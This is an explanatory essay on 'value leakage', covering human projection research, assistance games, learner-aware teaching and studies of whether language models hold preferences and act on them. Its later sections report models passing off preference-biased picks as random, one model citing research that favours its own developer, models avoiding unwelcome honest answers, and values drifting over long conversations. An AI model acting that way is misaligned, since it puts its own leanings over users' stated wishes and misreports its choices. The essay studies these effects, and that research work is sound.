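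In *Self-other generalisation shapes social interaction and is disrupted in borderline personality disorder*, Barnby, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether people start from their own preferences when predicting someone else's. They studied 50 people with borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable relationships and emotions, and 53 people without it. Participants first made 36 choices about splitting points with a stranger. For example, they might choose between giving each person 5 points and taking 10 while the stranger got 5. They then predicted 54 choices by a new partner, finding out each time whether they were right, and finally made another 36 choices of their own.

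The researchers summarised each person's preferences with two numbers, α and β:

value = α × own points + β × max(own points − partner's points, 0).

A negative β means the person dislikes being ahead. In the example, the unequal split is worth 10α + 5β and the equal split is worth 5α, so the person chooses the equal one if β is below −α.

In the model that best described the group without the disorder, people used their own α and β as their first guess about the partner, and their preferences later moved towards the partner's. The group with the disorder fitted a different model, in which people formed a separate guess about the partner and kept their own preferences unchanged. Their guesses about the partner's β started close to zero, which is neutral. Each model described only a little over half of its group, so these patterns are only tendencies.

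People without the disorder predicted 77.2% of their partner's choices correctly and people with it 72.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The data are still consistent with the first group having a true advantage as large as five or six of the 54 predictions. The computer had picked partners who would agree with the participant only about half the time, so someone who predicted their own choices throughout would have scored about 49%. Those who began by projecting must therefore have learned a good deal. Projection would have helped with a partner who had similar preferences, but the matching ruled out such partners.

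### Projection in language models

When a language model knows nothing about a user, it gives a default answer, which may suit some people much better than others. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared the default answers of 21 models with the answers people preferred. People's preferences varied widely within each country, while the models' answers mostly expressed secular and self-expressive values. Some models' answers in Hindi moved towards traditional values and an emphasis on survival. For a user with other values, such defaults have much the same effect as projection. The comparison measured only the models' answers, so it does not show what the models believed about users.

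Betley and colleagues came closer to testing those beliefs. They asked models to score 100 leisure activities on how much the model liked them and, separately, on how good they would be for the user. The two scores were highly correlated. The models may have projected their tastes onto users, but their stated tastes may equally have come from judgements about what is good for people. A clearer test would compare how much evidence a model needs to recognise that a user shares its values with how much it needs to recognise that a user doesn't.

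### The assumption of identical payoffs

Assistance games rule out value leakage by definition, because both players receive the same payoff and the machine lacks only information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which a principal, such as an employer, chooses incentives that will lead an agent, such as an employee, to act in the principal's interest. Employees have desires of their own, so they may need an incentive even when they know exactly what the employer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that misalignment in AI comes entirely from missing information, since a designer who could describe the correct reward function could program it into the machine.

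This assumption is reasonable for a planner that maximises a formula its designer wrote. It is less safe for a language model, which acquires its tendencies from huge amounts of text and feedback. A developer may know what values the model should have and still fail to instil them.

The slot machines show how much depends on the assumption. Suppose the assistant maximises

(1 − w) × the person's payoff + w × its own payoff,

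where w is the weight it gives to its own tastes. If it knows the person loves chocolate, it plays A as long as w is below 0.5. A small w does no harm here because the person cares about the choice as much as the assistant does. It matters more when the person is nearly indifferent, since the assistant overrides them whenever their loss is less than w/(1 − w) times its own gain. At a w of 0.1, that is one ninth.

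Uncertainty gives a small w far more influence. If the assistant thinks the person is equally likely to love chocolate or nuts, every machine looks equally good for them, so any w above zero makes it play C. It also has less to gain by asking. The value of a truthful answer falls from 0.275 per play to

0.275 × (1 − 2w).

The value of asking halves when w is 0.25 and disappears when w is 0.5. If questions take effort, the assistant will therefore ask fewer than the person would like.

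The person also gains a reason to exaggerate. At a w of 0.6, an assistant that knows their true scores plays C. If they could convince it that all their scores were more than 1.5 times as large, it would play A. In an assistance game, the human has no such reason.

### Teaching a learner that has its own preferences

An employer can respond to an employee's preferences by changing the pay, and a teacher can respond to a student's by changing the lesson. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that shows a vegetarian how to roast a chicken. The demonstration may be perfect, but the vegetarian won't follow it and may learn nothing useful about cooking.

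Their learner uses inverse reinforcement learning and tries to match the teacher's feature totals, but it also has preferences about what to avoid. Suppose an assistant refuses to play A. If the chocolate lover demonstrates A, the closest the assistant can get to that mix of foods is to play B 88% of the time and C 12%, which is worth 0.47 to them. If they had demonstrated B, the assistant could have copied it exactly and earned them 0.50. In general, the gain from allowing for the learner's preferences is

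best reward the learner will accept − reward from its closest match to the teacher's ideal.

This can't be negative, because the closest match is itself something the learner accepts.

The researchers tested the idea in simulated grids where stars were worth 1, plus signs 0.9 and dots 0.2. Learners avoided coloured cells near some of the objects. The table shows the average reward each learner collected after watching a teacher.

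| Number of things the learner avoids | Teacher ignores them | Teacher allows for them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 1.30 |

One teacher ignored the learner's preferences and headed for the stars. A learner that avoided the stars learned almost nothing from this, even when it would have collected plus signs. The teacher that considered the learner's preferences demonstrated rewards the learner would collect.

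A teacher that doesn't know the learner's preferences can discover them over several rounds by giving a demonstration, watching what the learner does, and adjusting the next demonstration. In one version, the teacher rules out behaviour that the learner has shown it won't match. In another, it aims to improve on what the learner just did. In tests, both did nearly as well as a fully informed teacher. The tests assumed that the learner tries to match the demonstration as well as its preferences allow, and that the teacher can measure the learner's behaviour exactly.

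The scores count only the teacher's reward, and even with the best teaching, the most restricted learner scored 1.30 out of a possible 8. Teaching can work around a learner's preferences, but they still reduce the teacher's reward. Learner-aware teaching would also require people to adapt to their AI assistants, which are supposed to adapt to them.

### Do language models have preferences?

Value leakage is a practical problem only if AI systems have preferences that guide what they do. A preference here means a stable tendency to choose one thing over another, with or without feelings.

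Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They used 500 outcomes and fitted each model's choices with

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. The formula resembles the softmax model, except that the random part of each utility follows a normal distribution instead of a Gumbel.

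This description fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, meaning that the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. Larger models also resembled one another more, which the researchers suspect comes from overlapping training data.

Many small comparisons can reveal a preference that a direct question would miss. From GPT-4o's choices, the researchers calculated that it valued one life in Japan as much as about ten in the United States, although the model may deny this if asked outright. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. However, both the comparisons and the open questions were hypothetical.

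In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start on whichever task they picked, so that their choices had a consequence. In one experiment, models chose between doing a certain number of items and doing twice as many. They chose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work of the same length, such as writing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models. More capable models also had more consistent preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues had found for hypothetical choices.

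In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Nearly all of them favoured "leisure" questions, which the researchers built from what models write when they can write about anything. The models also preferred well-written questions, so their preference for leisure questions may partly reflect the polish of machine-written text. They strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. The effect size implies that a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time.

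The aversion to unwelcome answers is the finding that matters most for an assistant. A model might recognise that a user wants frank criticism and still steer towards easier topics. The experiment doesn't show that this happens, because the models chose between questions and had no user whose wishes they were supposed to follow.

### Stated preferences and behaviour

A model can rank outcomes consistently without acting on the ranking. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average. Wang and colleagues report that Zhou and Ackerman then tried to use these preferences to motivate better work and found no reliable effect. Employers usually motivate people by rewarding them with something they want, but this may therefore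 not work on a language model.

Betley and colleagues found some contrary evidence in an exploratory experiment, where models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Whether a preference affects effort may depend on the task, and neither result justifies a general rule.

Abels and colleagues measured three open models' concern for others, equality and the environment with 15 tests, most of them established in research on people. The models then played three games with a scripted partner, in which they could contribute to a public good, help to prevent a shared loss, or draw on a shared resource. In the tests, the models weighted the partner's payoff about as much as their own. In the games, they gave it a weight close to zero, and they usually gave the environment less weight than in the tests.

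Poor planning can't fully explain the difference, because the difference remained in the final round, when there were no later moves to plan. Without refitting, estimates from a model's choices in one game generally predicted its choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the model perfectly pursued the preferences in its instructions. The partners' rules were public and the games lasted at most five rounds, so the estimates might transfer less well to longer dealings with real people.

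### What an assistant does with values it has learned

Developers can separate projection from value leakage by asking an assistant to predict what a user would choose and then letting it choose on the user's behalf. Bad predictions point to a failure of inference. If the predictions are good but the choices are bad, the assistant has inferred what the user wants but isn't acting on it, which a test of prediction alone would miss.

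Abels and colleagues told the models what to value, then estimated from their choices in games how much weight they gave each value. The 24 profiles included a purely selfish player and one that cared only about the environment. The models' choices clearly reflected broad differences between profiles, but not exact priorities. Models told to give material payoffs a third of the weight behaved almost the same, on average, as models told to give them half, with estimated weights of 0.47 and 0.48. When the instructions gave the environment all the weight, the estimate was 0.99 in the game about preventing a loss but only 0.42 in the one about a shared resource. Preserving the shared resource can also raise a player's own earnings, so choices in that game may be a poor guide to motive. Even so, an assistant that has correctly inferred how a user balances money against the environment may not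 reproduce that balance when it acts.

In a test by Betley and colleagues, the user states a simple wish, so the model doesn't have to infer it. A group of friends can't agree on a weekend activity and asks a model to pick one of two completely at random, without considering any preferences. The researchers measured the correlation between how much a model said it liked each activity and how often it picked that activity. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the correlation was 0.82. It fell to 0.53 when the model could look up the exact time and use the digits for randomness, and to 0.14 when it could flip a virtual coin.

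The clock helped less than the coin because GPT-5.5 often decided what the digits meant after seeing them. An even number could stand for the hike on one occasion and an odd number on another. A coin leaves less room for this because it has an obvious rule, heads for the first option. Most of the models tested were biased, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were not when they reasoned at maximum length. The models usually presented their biased picks as random. A model's own tastes correlate with its view of what is good for users, so the researchers can't rule out that it was trying to help, though that would still go against what the friends had asked for.

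A harder case to detect involved career advice. A user with an interesting job is offered better-paid but duller work and asks only for relevant research papers. One paper argues that employees can reshape their jobs, which usually supports taking the offer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Each answer looks reasonable by itself, so someone has to compare many of them to see the bias. OpenAI's models showed no such bias in this test, and Google's slightly disfavoured their own company. Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of its answers when Anthropic made the offer, while the other models almost never did.

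These biases are often small, and the researchers didn't test high-stakes decisions. They also found that narrow instructions can help. When coding agents graded answers labelled with the names of different models, asking them to load only the data needed for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. Instructions this narrow are harder to give a personal assistant, which is useful because it can exercise judgement.

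A model's own leanings have more time to return in a long conversation. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) had three open models talk with a simulated user for ten turns, and estimated from each model's internal activity which of two opposing values it was expressing. By default, all three favoured self-direction over security and concern for others over power. When the researchers steered a model one way and the user pushed the other, the influence that matched the model's original leaning usually prevailed.

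This drift sometimes occurred even when the user and the instructions agreed. When both favoured security, the two Llama models steered by a written instruction still moved back towards self-direction by about one standard deviation between the first turn and the last. The third model, Qwen, did not. Steering a model by directly changing its internal activity had a more lasting effect but could make its replies less coherent. The users were simulated and the measure of values was imprecise, but a check of only the first reply would have missed the drift. Someone who wants cautious advice could get it at the start of a conversation but get advice that favours independence by the end.
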